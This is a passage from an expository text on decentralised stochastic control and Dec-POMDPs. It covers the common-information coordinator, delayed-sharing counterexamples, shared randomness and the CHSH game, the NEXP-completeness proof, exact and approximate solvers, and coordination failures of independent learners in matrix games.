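The coordinator tells both agents to follow their bits while $p$ lies between 0.36 and 0.64. Outside that range it tells both to ignore their bits and name the more likely state. At $p = 0.7$, an agent that sees a 0 believes the state is probably 0, since $0.3 \times 0.8$ exceeds $0.7 \times 0.2$, but it should still name 1 because its teammate will name 1 whatever bit it sees.

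Suppose $p = 1/2$ and agent 1 shares its bit before they act. The common belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2, both agents name the state that agent 1's bit indicates, and the expected reward rises from 0.64 to 0.80. Agent 2 ignores its own bit, although that bit is just as accurate. Sharing both bits would not raise the expected reward further in this step. The bits agree with probability 0.68 and are then right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. They disagree with probability 0.32, and the agents then make the same guess, which is right half the time, so the expected reward is still $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$.

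Now let the team act twice, with fresh bits each time, and let both agents see the actions after the first step. If both followed their bits, each action reveals the bit behind it. With probability 0.68 the actions agree, and both agents then name the same state again. Otherwise the common belief returns to 1/2 and they follow their new bits. The second step earns

$$0.68 \times \frac{0.64}{0.68} + 0.32 \times 0.64 = 0.8448,$$

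or about 0.845. Had the first actions stayed hidden, each agent would hold two private bits at the second step. The best plan would then be for both to name 1 unless both their bits are 0 (or the mirror image), which earns only 0.666.

The coordinator also considers the information that an action will reveal. For example, with $p = 0.7$ and two steps, naming 1 is best for the first step alone, but it reveals nothing about the agents' bits.

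| First step | Reward, step 1 | Reward, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both name 1 | 0.70 | 0.768 | 1.468 |
| both name their bits | 0.64 | 0.864 | 1.504 |

The optimal coordinator therefore gives up 0.06 now to gain 0.096 later. This is signalling, as in Witsenhausen's problem, but here the dynamic program automatically accounts for both the loss and the gain.

### Why the team loses nothing and needs no real coordinator

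A rule $g^i$ for agent $i$ maps the common information $C$ and the agent's private information $\ell^i$ to an action. For a fixed value of $C$, the rule is a function of $\ell^i$ alone, which is a prescription. A coordinator that issues these prescriptions produces the same actions as the original rules for every random outcome. Conversely, any plan for the coordinator defines a rule for each agent, which applies the prescription for the observed value of $C$ to $\ell^i$. The two sets of policies correspond one to one, and corresponding policies have the same cost, so the coordinator's best plan is a team-optimal joint policy.

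No one has to act as the coordinator, because every agent has the common information that the coordinator would use. Each agent can do the whole computation and use only its own prescription. The designer can also do the computation beforehand and give each agent a table. The agents cannot predict each other's actions, but they know the rule that produces them. If several lists of prescriptions are equally good, the agents need a common tie-breaking rule, as they would with full information.

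The coordinator saves computation by treating each value of the common information separately. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two agents see the same common bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. Each agent has 16 rules, so there are 256 joint policies to compare. The coordinator compares 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the common bit, or 32 in all. Over two steps, there are $2^{40}$ joint policies, about a trillion, while the coordinator compares about $2^{14}$ pairs of prescriptions, or 16,000.

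Analysing best replies can shrink the problem further before the coordinator is introduced. For example, the two devices that share a radio channel can ignore their past buffer contents. Nayyar and colleagues apply the coordinator to a version in which the channel is always idle. A device without a packet cannot transmit, so a prescription only specifies whether a device transmits when it has a packet.

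If each of two devices has a packet with probability $q$, a packet gets through with probability $q$ when only one device is allowed to transmit, and with probability $2q(1-q)$ when both are. For a single step, allowing both is better when $q$ is below one half. After a collision, both devices know that both buffers are full, so the coordinator lets only one of them transmit.

### Where the method becomes too expensive

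The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of values that private information can take. With $k$ private bits there are $2^k$ values, so an agent with two actions has $2^{2^k}$ prescriptions.

| Private bits per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

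The air jets without a camera each had five yes-or-no sensor readings and three valve settings. Even if a jet used only its latest readings, it would have $3^{32}$ possible prescriptions, or about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$, and there are 96 jets. The coordinator must choose among all their combinations for each common belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Methods for single-agent POMDPs help with the beliefs, because with finitely many steps and prescriptions $V_t$ consists of linear pieces, as $\max(0.64, p, 1-p)$ does, but they do not reduce the number of prescriptions.

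A best-reply argument can sometimes reduce the number of prescriptions to consider. In the hidden-bit example with hidden actions, an agent's best reply depends only on how many of its bits are 1, whatever rule its teammate uses. With five bits, the agent needs to distinguish only six counts instead of 32 bit strings, so it has $2^6 = 64$ prescriptions instead of 4.3 billion. No such argument works for every team, because complexity theorists have proved that planning for teams with private observations has no efficient general method.

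Teneketzis's *The Common Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* describes two extremes. If the agents have no private information, a prescription is just an action, and the coordinator solves an ordinary POMDP. If they have no common information, the coordinator never observes anything, so it must choose every rule in advance as a function of an agent's entire private history. The method then becomes a search over whole policies. In Witsenhausen's problem, choosing agent 1's prescription means choosing the whole function $f$, so using a coordinator makes the problem no easier.

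When the agents share nothing, the dynamic program remains correct, but it has no common observations with which to split the problem into smaller ones. Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi (2026) write in *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* that the approach "fails" in this case, which is too strong.

Information that is almost common does not count as common either. Suppose agent 1 sends its bit over a link that loses one message in a hundred, and gets no confirmation. Agent 2 nearly always knows the bit, but agent 1 can't be sure that the message arrived. So the coordinator cannot use the bit, and each agent's prescription must cover the case in which the message was lost.

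### Sharing with a delay

In a team with $k$-step delayed sharing, the common information at time $t$ is everyone's observations and actions up to time $t-k$. Each agent's private information is its last $k$ observations and last $k-1$ actions. If observations and actions are binary, an agent has one private bit when $k=1$, three when $k=2$ and five when $k=3$, so the table above gives the number of prescriptions for each delay.

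Witsenhausen proposed this structure in 1971 and asserted a *separation* result. He claimed that the agents can replace the growing shared record with a belief about the past state of the system at which that record ends, combine this belief with their private information, and forget the rest. Charalambous and Stavrou report in *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns* that the claim is correct for a delay of one step, but that Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand showed in 1978 that it is false for a delay of two.

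With a one-step delay, an agent's only private information is its latest observation. That observation depends on the state and on noise, so a belief about the state also determines the probability of each observation. With a two-step delay, an agent's private information also includes its previous action, which its teammates can't predict without knowing what it was based on.

Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample, which *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) sets out, has two agents, three steps and only two real decisions. A version with a convenient cost shows what goes wrong. At step 1, agent 1 sees $x_1$ and agent 2 sees $x_2$, two standard normal numbers with covariance 0.5. The system then keeps only their sum, $s = x_1 + x_2$. At step 2, agent 2 chooses $u_2$ knowing only $x_2$. At step 3, agent 1 chooses $u_1$. By then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are common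 information, but agent 1 has not yet seen $u_2$. The team pays

$$E\big[(s - u_2 - u_1)^2 + u_1^2\big].$$

Agent 2's best action is its estimate of the sum, $u_2 = 1.5\,x_2$. Agent 1 knows $x_2$ and this rule, so it computes $u_2$ and removes half of what remains of the sum. The cost is 0.375.

Under the separation claim, agent 1 would keep only the belief about the state, which here is the exact value of $s$. But many different pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ have the same sum, so agent 1 could no longer compute $u_2$. The best the team could do is $u_2 = 1.2\,x_2$ and $u_1 = 0.2\,s$, at a cost of 0.6. (These linear rules are optimal by Radner's theorem, because under this restriction agent 1 uses nothing that depends on $u_2$.)

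The coordinator avoids the error because its belief covers the agents' private information as well as the state. Given $x_2$ and the prescription from step 2, it assigns probability 1 to $u_2 = 1.5\,x_2$. Nayyar and colleagues used this belief to solve the delayed-sharing problem for any delay, forty years after Witsenhausen posed it. To act optimally, an agent needs only its own private information and the common belief, which covers the current state and all agents' private information.

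In an April 2026 paper, Charalambous and colleagues try to avoid the search over prescriptions by giving each agent its own dynamic program, with the teammates' rules fixed at their optimal replies. Each agent tracks a private belief about the state and its teammates' private information, along with a common belief, and at each step optimises over actions instead of functions. Charalambous and Stavrou derive similar equations after replacing the observations with independent noise, as in Witsenhausen's 1988 reduction.

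These equations are much closer to ordinary dynamic programming, but they characterise only person-by-person optimality. In the two-action game, for example, they hold when both agents always play 1. Charalambous and colleagues present their result as settling the question that Witsenhausen's claim left open. The result settles it for person-by-person optimality, but finding a team optimum still requires either the coordinator's search, which takes more computation, or some special structure.

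In linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a linear policy is optimal when agents share information with a one-step delay, because the information structure is partially nested. With a delay of two steps or more, an action can affect a teammate's observation before the teammate learns what the action was based on. The information structure is then nonclassical, and the optimal policy may be nonlinear.

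In *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams*, Nguyen and Malikopoulos (2026) look for good linear policies in this setting. They start from a stable linear policy and add a correction to each agent's action. The correction is a linear function of the differences between the agent's recent observations and the values predicted from the common information. They derive an exact formula for how the long-run cost changes with the correction coefficients, then improve the coefficients step by step.

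In an example with two agents and a five-step delay, the method lowered the cost by 28% compared with the starting policy. The example shows how much a team can lose by using its private information badly, but not how close the result is to the optimum. Nguyen and Malikopoulos note that their method cannot find improvements that require several agents to change their policies together, so it may miss even the best linear policy.

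### Shared coins

Common information is useful because it is correlated with the state or the agents' private information. *Common randomness* is a random signal, such as a coin toss, that all agents see but that is independent of both. In the hidden-bit example at $p = 1/2$, sharing a private bit raises the one-step reward from 0.64 to 0.80, while sharing a coin toss leaves it unchanged.

The reason is general. Suppose the agents follow joint policy $\pi_w$ when the shared signal is $w$. The signal is independent of everything else, so the expected cost is

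$$\sum_w P(w)\,J(\pi_w) \;\ge\; \min_w J(\pi_w).$$

An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the team does at least as well by ignoring the signal and always using the best $\pi_w$. The coordinator's equations give the same result, because a coin toss does not change the common belief.

The argument holds only if the probability distribution is fixed, expected cost is the only objective, and a designer can find the best joint policy in advance. Otherwise, a shared coin can help. Suppose an opponent who knows the team's policy, but not the result of any coin toss, picks the number 1 or 2. The team wins if its two agents both name the other number. If the agents follow fixed rules, the opponent always wins. If each agent tosses its own coin, the team wins a quarter of the time, and with a shared coin it wins half the time. A shared coin can also help agents who are still searching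 for a policy, because it lets them all try a new one at the same time.

### Shared quantum states

Two agents can share something more useful than a coin. In the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, a referee tosses two fair coins and shows one result, 0 or 1, to each agent. Each agent then answers 0 or 1 without communicating. The agents win by giving different answers if both coins show 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise.

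This is a static team problem, and no pair of fixed rules wins in all four cases. To do so, agent 1's answer to 0 would have to match both of agent 2's answers, so agent 2 would always have to give the same answer. But agent 1's answer to 1 would have to match one of agent 2's answers and differ from the other, which is impossible if they are the same. The agents can therefore win at most three cases out of four, or 0.75, and they achieve this by always answering 0. By the averaging argument, a shared coin cannot raise this value.

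Now suppose that the agents share a pair of entangled photons. If they measure the polarisation of their photons at angles that differ by $\delta$, quantum mechanics predicts that the results match with probability $\cos^2\delta$. Agent 1 measures at 0° if its coin shows 0 and at 45° if it shows 1. Agent 2 measures at 22.5° or −22.5°. Each answers with its result. The angles differ by 22.5° in the three cases where the answers should match, and by 67.5° in the case where they should differ. The probability of winning is the same in all four cases:

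$$\cos^2 22.5^\circ = \sin^2 67.5^\circ \approx 0.854.$$

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy does better. The photons carry no message between the agents, since each agent's two possible results are equally likely whatever the other measures. They also differ from a shared coin, because no signal fixed beforehand can produce these correlations. The averaging argument therefore does not cover them, since it assumes that each answer depends only on the agent's own observation and such a signal.

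The coordinator's optimum is therefore the best a team can do with its information and any amount of shared randomness, but a team that shares entangled particles can sometimes do better. In 2015, physicists in Delft played the game with entangled electrons 1.3 kilometres apart and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%.

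## How hard it is to compute the best joint policy

The coordinator's search over prescriptions becomes unmanageable after a few private observations. Complexity theorists have proved that no method can be fast on every problem of this kind, though a cleverer method might do better on many of them.

### The formal model

A *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP) with a finite horizon consists of:

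- $N$ agents, and a finite set of states $x$ with a known starting distribution;
- a finite set of actions $u^i$ for each agent;
- the probability $P(x' \mid x,\mathbf{u})$ that the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ takes the system from $x$ to $x'$;
- a finite set of observations $y^i$ for each agent, and the probability $O(y^1,\dots,y^N \mid x',\mathbf{u})$ that the agents receive them when $\mathbf{u}$ has led to $x'$;
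- a reward $r(x,\mathbf{u})$ that the whole team shares;
- a horizon $T$, the number of steps.

Agent $i$'s policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations that the agent may have received so far. The policy doesn't need the agent's own past actions as input, because the agent can work them out from the policy and its past observations. The team wants the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. (Work on Dec-POMDPs usually maximises rewards, so higher numbers are better from here on.) With one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

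The standard small example is the tiger problem, which *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes. Two agents stand before two doors. A tiger waits behind one and a treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Once anyone opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again, and an agent that was listening cannot tell that this has happened. The rewards in the usual version are:

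| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| both listen | −2 |
| both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| one opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 |
| both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| they open different doors | −100 |
| one opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

With three steps, the best plan is to listen twice. At the last step, each agent opens the other door if it heard the tiger on the same side both times, and otherwise listens again. Each agent hears two correct sounds with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225 and one of each with probability 0.255. The last step earns 9.19 on average, and the two rounds of listening subtract 4, which leaves 5.19. If the agents could pool what they heard, they could earn 13.02. With four steps, the best plan is to listen three times and open a door only after three matching sounds. This earns 4.80, less than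 with three steps, because the agents cannot skip a step and the extra round of listening loses more reward than the extra evidence adds. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives the same optimal values for three and four steps.

### Counting the policies

In three steps of the tiger problem, an agent acts once before hearing anything, once after one sound and once after two. There are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories at which it must choose among three actions, so it has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies. In general, an agent with $k$ actions and $m$ observations has

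$$k^{\,1+m+m^2+\dots+m^{T-1}}$$

policies. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer checking a billion joint policies per second would need more than two days for horizon 4 and about 12 trillion years for horizon 5. For one air jet without the camera, the number of three-step policies already has 505 digits.

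A large number of possible policies does not prove that a problem is hard. A single controller with partial observations has just as many policies for the same numbers of actions and observations, but its problem is much easier.

### Three levels of difficulty

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, and three of these classes matter here. For planning, the question is whether some joint policy earns at least a given reward $K$.

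- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- *NEXP* contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Finding the proof may take much longer.

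Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into that problem, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. A single controller with partial observations can work through its tree of possible histories one branch at a time, reusing the same memory, because its best action after one history does not depend on what it would do after another. A team cannot solve its branches separately, because each agent's best action depends on its teammates' entire decision rules.

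Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that deciding whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$ is NEXP-complete. This holds for any fixed number of agents, two or more, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without the limit on the horizon, the problem is still NEXP-hard, but the proof that it belongs to NEXP no longer works.

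Showing that the problem is in NEXP is the easier half of proving it NEXP-complete. A proposed joint policy is a table with exponentially many entries, so writing it down takes exponential time. A computer can then go through every sequence of observations, work out the probability of each state, and add up the rewards, also in exponential time.

Solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-hard, and P and NEXP are known to be different, so no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, whereas the same claim about NP-hard problems assumes that P and NP differ. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, then no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in exponential time either.

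### Two witnesses and a tiled floor

The hardness proof starts from a tiling problem that is NEXP-complete. The problem is to decide whether an $n \times n$ floor can be covered with given types of square tile, with a particular type in the top left corner, while following rules about which types may lie side by side and which may lie one above the other. The number $n$ is written in binary, so a short description can specify a very large floor. For example, ten binary digits are enough for each coordinate of a floor with 1,024 squares on a side, which has more than a million squares.

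Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman published the simplest form of the argument in 2000. They turn the puzzle into a Dec-POMDP in which the two agents are like witnesses whom an examiner questions in separate rooms. The system picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time, and tells each agent the position of one of them. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses 1 if the two answers fail any of these checks, and otherwise loses nothing:

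- if the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same;
- if agent 1's square is the top left corner, its tile must be the required type;
- if agent 2's square lies immediately to the right of agent 1's or immediately below it, the rules must allow those two tiles together.

If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand and never lose. Conversely, if a joint policy never loses, the agents always give the same answer for the same square, so they both follow the same tiling, and the other checks ensure that it is valid. The best expected reward is therefore zero if a valid tiling exists and negative if none does.

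A single agent that heard both positions could cheat by picking any permitted pair of tiles for those two squares, then naming a different tile for the same square next time. With two agents, neither knows which position the other was given, so they need one assignment of tiles to squares that works for every possible pair of positions.

The Dec-POMDP also has to be small for the translation to be efficient. Its state keeps a few running records as the digits of the two positions arrive, because there are too many possible positions to store them in full. To check whether column 4 follows column 3, for example, it compares 011 with 100, starting from the rightmost digit. Adding 1 to a binary number turns the ones at its end into zeros and the next zero into a one, and a tiny machine can check this pattern without storing either number. On the floor with a million squares, the questions take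 40 steps and the answers take one.

### Decentralisation, not just uncertainty

In this construction neither agent sees the running records, so part of the state is hidden from the team as a whole. To test whether this hidden part causes the difficulty, Bernstein and colleagues studied the *decentralised MDP*, a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state.

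With three agents, hardness follows directly from adding to the original two a third agent that sees everything but has only one action and affects nothing. The 2000 paper left the two-agent case open, and the 2002 paper settled it with a more elaborate construction. In this case, the two agents' combined observations must reveal how their squares are related, but neither agent may learn this before answering. The system therefore takes their answers first, then asks each agent to repeat its position digit by digit, and works out from these replies whether the squares were equal or adjacent.

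An agent could lie at this stage to avoid a penalty. To prevent this, the system stores one randomly chosen digit of each agent's position and shows it only to the other agent. An agent that misreports its stored digit loses, and because it does not know which digit was stored, any lie risks a penalty.

| Who knows the state | Finite-horizon planning, horizon below the number of states |
|---|---|
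| one controller, exactly (MDP) | P-complete |
| one controller, in part (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more agents, exactly if they pooled their observations | NEXP-complete |
| two or more agents, in part (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |

Zilberstein later told Manning CICS, the computing college of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, that the difficulty comes from "not just uncertainty, but decentralization".

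Some decentralised problems were already known to be hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1982 that a simple decision problem with two agents is NP-complete, and the result by Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans on static teams followed in 1985. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. In both of these earlier problems, each agent acts once and the problem description lists every observation it might receive, so its rule is no longer than the description. In a Dec-POMDP, observations accumulate into exponentially many histories that the description doesn't list, so an agent's rule can be exponentially longer than the description, and the difficulty rises from NP to NEXP.

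### Approximate answers and endless horizons

Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not remove the difficulty. Zinovi Rabinovich, Claudia Goldman and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved in 2003 that finding approximate solutions is also NEXP-hard. The tiling puzzle gives a sense of why. If no tiling exists, at least one of the $n^4$ pairs of questions must catch the agents out, so they lose at least $1/n^4$ on average. That is tiny for a large floor, but the designer of the problem can raise the penalty from 1 to $n^4$, a number that takes only about 41 binary digits to write when $n = 1{,}024$. The best expected reward is then either 0 or at most −1, and an estimate within 0.4 of the true value still solves the puzzle. (This argument does not cover errors measured as a fraction of the largest penalty.)

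Over an infinite horizon, the exact question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. The same is true for a single controller with partial observations, so decentralisation is not the cause. If the team discounts later rewards, a designer who accepts a small error can truncate the problem to a finite horizon. With $\beta = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total. The truncated problem is finite, but 66 steps is still a long horizon for a Dec-POMDP.

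### Teams that are easier to plan for

Planning is only as hard as in an MDP if all agents see the state, and the problem becomes a POMDP if they share all observations instantly and without penalty. When sending messages carries a penalty, communication may not make planning easier in the worst case, because the penalty may be so large that the best plan never uses messages. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied.

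Independence helps much more. To avoid the 2002 result, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues' *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* introduced a class of teams in which each agent has its own local state, affected only by its own actions, and the agents are connected through the reward. Two rovers exploring separate sites are an example, if the value of what one collects depends on what the other collects. If each rover sees its own local state and nothing of the other's, its history contains no information about the other rover, so it can act on its current local state and the time alone. With 50 local states and ten steps, its rule is a table of at most 500 entries. A computer can check such a table in polynomial time, so the question is in NP. For some teams that only have to reach a goal, Goldman and Zilberstein give algorithms that find the optimum in polynomial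 time.

Between these extremes, suitable information sharing in partially nested teams allows algorithms that run only slightly slower than polynomial time, as *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) shows. For nonclassical teams, deciding what to communicate is intractable in general.

### How solvers avoid checking every policy

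The main exact method is *multi-agent A\**, which Daniel Szer, François Charpillet and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced in 2005. It builds a joint policy from the first step onwards and gives each unfinished plan an optimistic estimate of the reward it could still lead to. One way to get this estimate is to assume that the agents will share all their observations from then on. The search always extends the plan with the highest estimate and can stop when that plan is complete.

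In the three-step tiger problem, a ninth of the 4.8 million joint policies begin with both agents opening the left door. That first step earns −15 on average. Even if the agents shared their observations, they could earn at most 10.8 on average in the remaining two steps, so none of these policies can average more than −4.2. Another policy averages 5.19, so the search can skip all of them.

*RS-MAA\**, a 2023 version, chooses the action for one history at a time. At the last step of the four-step tiger problem, each of the two agents has eight histories, so choosing all 16 actions at once would create 43 million branches. Choosing them one by one creates three branches per choice, and the search can abandon a bad partial set of choices before completing it. The method also merges histories that imply the same beliefs about the state and the teammate. For example, an agent that has only listened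 can treat the observations left-left-right and left-right-left as the same history.

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) calls RS-MAA\* the state-of-the-art exact algorithm and extends it to agents whose communication links come and go. RS-MAA\* still handles only short horizons. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) reports that it reaches horizon 10 in box pushing, where two robots must cooperate to move a large box, and horizon 6 in a task where two agents try to meet on a small grid. Reaching horizon 10 is nevertheless impressive, because the number of policies for just one box-pushing robot at that horizon has about 1.5 million digits.

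### Reaching horizon 100

Koops and colleagues go ten times further by giving up the guarantee of an exact optimum. They consider only policies in which each agent acts on its last few observations, usually two or three, and they limit the number of unfinished plans the search may extend. A separate search computes an upper bound on the value of any joint policy by supposing that the agents learn the true state every few steps. The optimal value lies between the value of the policy they find and this upper bound.

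Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, use a central planner for a team whose agents will act separately. The planner keeps a table of the joint probabilities of the hidden state and all the agents' histories. At each step it chooses one agent's decision rule, then the next agent's, and so on. It can still find the best joint policy this way, because it takes into account how each choice affects the best choices that can follow. Choosing one rule takes time polynomial in the size of the table, whereas choosing them all together can take doubly exponential time. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, because the table can grow exponentially with the horizon.

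The table below compares the two methods at horizon 100. Each ceiling is the lowest that Koops and colleagues report, from their own search or another method. In the Mars problem, two rovers do experiments at several sites, some of which need both rovers.

| Problem | Koops and colleagues | Peralez and colleagues | Ceiling | Best policy as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box pushing | 2,433.5 | 2,366.2 | 2,453.4 | 99% |
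| Mars rovers | 244.0 | 255.2 | 265.7 | 96% |
| tiger | 170.9 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 83% |

For box pushing, Koops and colleagues already reached 2,431.4 in nine seconds with their fast settings; their thorough settings took 401 seconds. Their Mars figure comes from a variant that also merges unlikely histories; without that merging they got 234.1. Peralez and colleagues allowed one hour on a single processor core. Their method also handled larger teams, such as seven robots collecting cans over ten steps. When the same algorithm had to choose all seven rules together, it ran out of time even with only two steps. No upper bound is available for these larger teams, so nobody knows how close the policies are to optimal.

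Other recent methods improve one agent's policy at a time. *Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning*, from *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025), does this for teams whose actions have deterministic effects, and was tested on problems with up to millions of states. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) keep each agent's policy small by giving it a fixed number of memory states. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

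Both methods can stop at a joint policy that is only person-by-person optimal. Sinha and colleagues make a good stopping point more likely by having the agents favour gambles at first. In their example, two agents earn 2 if both play *a*, 6 if both play *b* and −10 if they differ. Each starts by playing *a* with probability 0.9. Agent 1 expects 0.8 from *a* and −8.4 from *b*, so ordinary best replies lead to (*a*, *a*). Suppose that the agents instead maximise

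$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log E\big[e^{\lambda r}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to high rewards when $\lambda$ is positive. With $\lambda = 1$, action *a* scores about 1.9 and *b* about 3.7. Agent 1 switches to *b*, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The algorithm then lowers $\lambda$ towards zero, so that it finishes with the ordinary expected reward. Sinha and colleagues report near-optimal results on several standard benchmarks, though they can guarantee only a local optimum.

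### What the theorem means for a particular problem

NEXP-completeness is a property of the whole family of Dec-POMDPs. A finite computation can find the optimum for any single Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon, and that computation may be short. The theorem implies only that every general method will be slow on some Dec-POMDPs, and the ones constructed in the proof are unusual. In them, an agent has to remember a long string of digits exactly and may need a different answer for each of a million strings.

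Many practical tasks are not this hard. In box pushing, robots that remember only their last three observations can achieve 99% of the upper bound on reward. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) reports that memory-bounded dynamic programming, which keeps only a few promising plans at each step, planned 100,000 steps ahead within 24 hours on a problem where two devices share a radio channel. The rewards looked optimal, although no exact method could confirm this.

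Because of the theorem, an efficient translation of every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of similar size would put all of NEXP inside PSPACE, which theorists consider very unlikely. A better formulation is therefore unlikely to remove the coordinator's enormous number of prescriptions in every case.

A problem with a small model can still be hard. The tiger problem has two states, yet at horizon 100 its best policy in the table is 17% below the upper bound. The bound may be too high, since methods for computing one usually assume the agents have information they would not have. The policies may also be suboptimal. Koops and colleagues note that at horizon 50, their search found policies that use three remembered observations, and that agents remembering four can do better, but the search space with four was too large for their method to find the improvement.

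## Learning to coordinate in a repeated one-step problem

Planning methods such as multi-agent A\* start from a complete model of the problem. Agents without a model must discover good joint actions by trying them, and they can fail even in a repeated game, which has only one state. A learner's action does not change that state, so it can ignore the future and estimate only the immediate reward of each of its own actions. Q-learning then shrinks to

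$$Q(u) \leftarrow Q(u) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(u)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward the learner has just received for action $u$, and the step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The estimate is a running average that gives recent rewards more weight.

### Two games that defeat averaging

Claus and Boutilier proposed two small team problems in 1998 that still serve as tests. In the climbing game, each agent picks *a*, *b* or *c*, and both receive the same reward:

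| | Agent 2 plays *a* | Agent 2 plays *b* | Agent 2 plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays *a* | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays *b* | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays *c* | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimum is (*a*, *a*), but an independent learner never sees this table. Suppose agent 2 is still exploring and plays its three actions equally often. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives agent 1's average payoffs for *a*, *b* and *c* as −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Agent 1 therefore switches to *c* and abandons *a*, which the optimum requires. Agent 2 does the same, because its actions average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 when agent 1 explores in the same way.

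At (*c*, *c*) the team earns 5. Agent 1 can raise this to 6 by switching to *b*, and agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to *b*. They stop there because (*b*, *b*) is an equilibrium. Agent 1 would prefer *a* to *c* only if agent 2 played *a* more than about 61% of the time, assuming agent 2 split its other plays equally between *b* and *c*.

The penalty game has a second trap:

| | Agent 2 plays *a* | Agent 2 plays *b* | Agent 2 plays *c* |
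|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays *a* | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| Agent 1 plays *b* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays *c* | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

The penalty $k$ is zero or negative. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses values from 0 down to −100 and notes that the optimum becomes harder to find as $k$ falls. At $k=-100$, actions *a* and *c* each average −30 with a partner who chooses uniformly at random, while *b* averages 0.67.

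Even agents that know the payoff table can fail to coordinate, because (*a*, *a*) and (*c*, *c*) are both optimal. If each agent tosses its own coin to choose between *a* and *c*, they mismatch half the time and earn −45 on average. A common tie-breaking rule again solves this, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that a shared random seed would too.

Garrido-Merchán also gives a game in which averaging leads to the worst equilibrium. Its reward matrix has rows (10, −20, 0), (−20, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 4). Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so both learners choose the third and earn 4 instead of 10. Neither can do better by switching alone, because that reduces the reward to 0.

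### Each learner changes the others' problem

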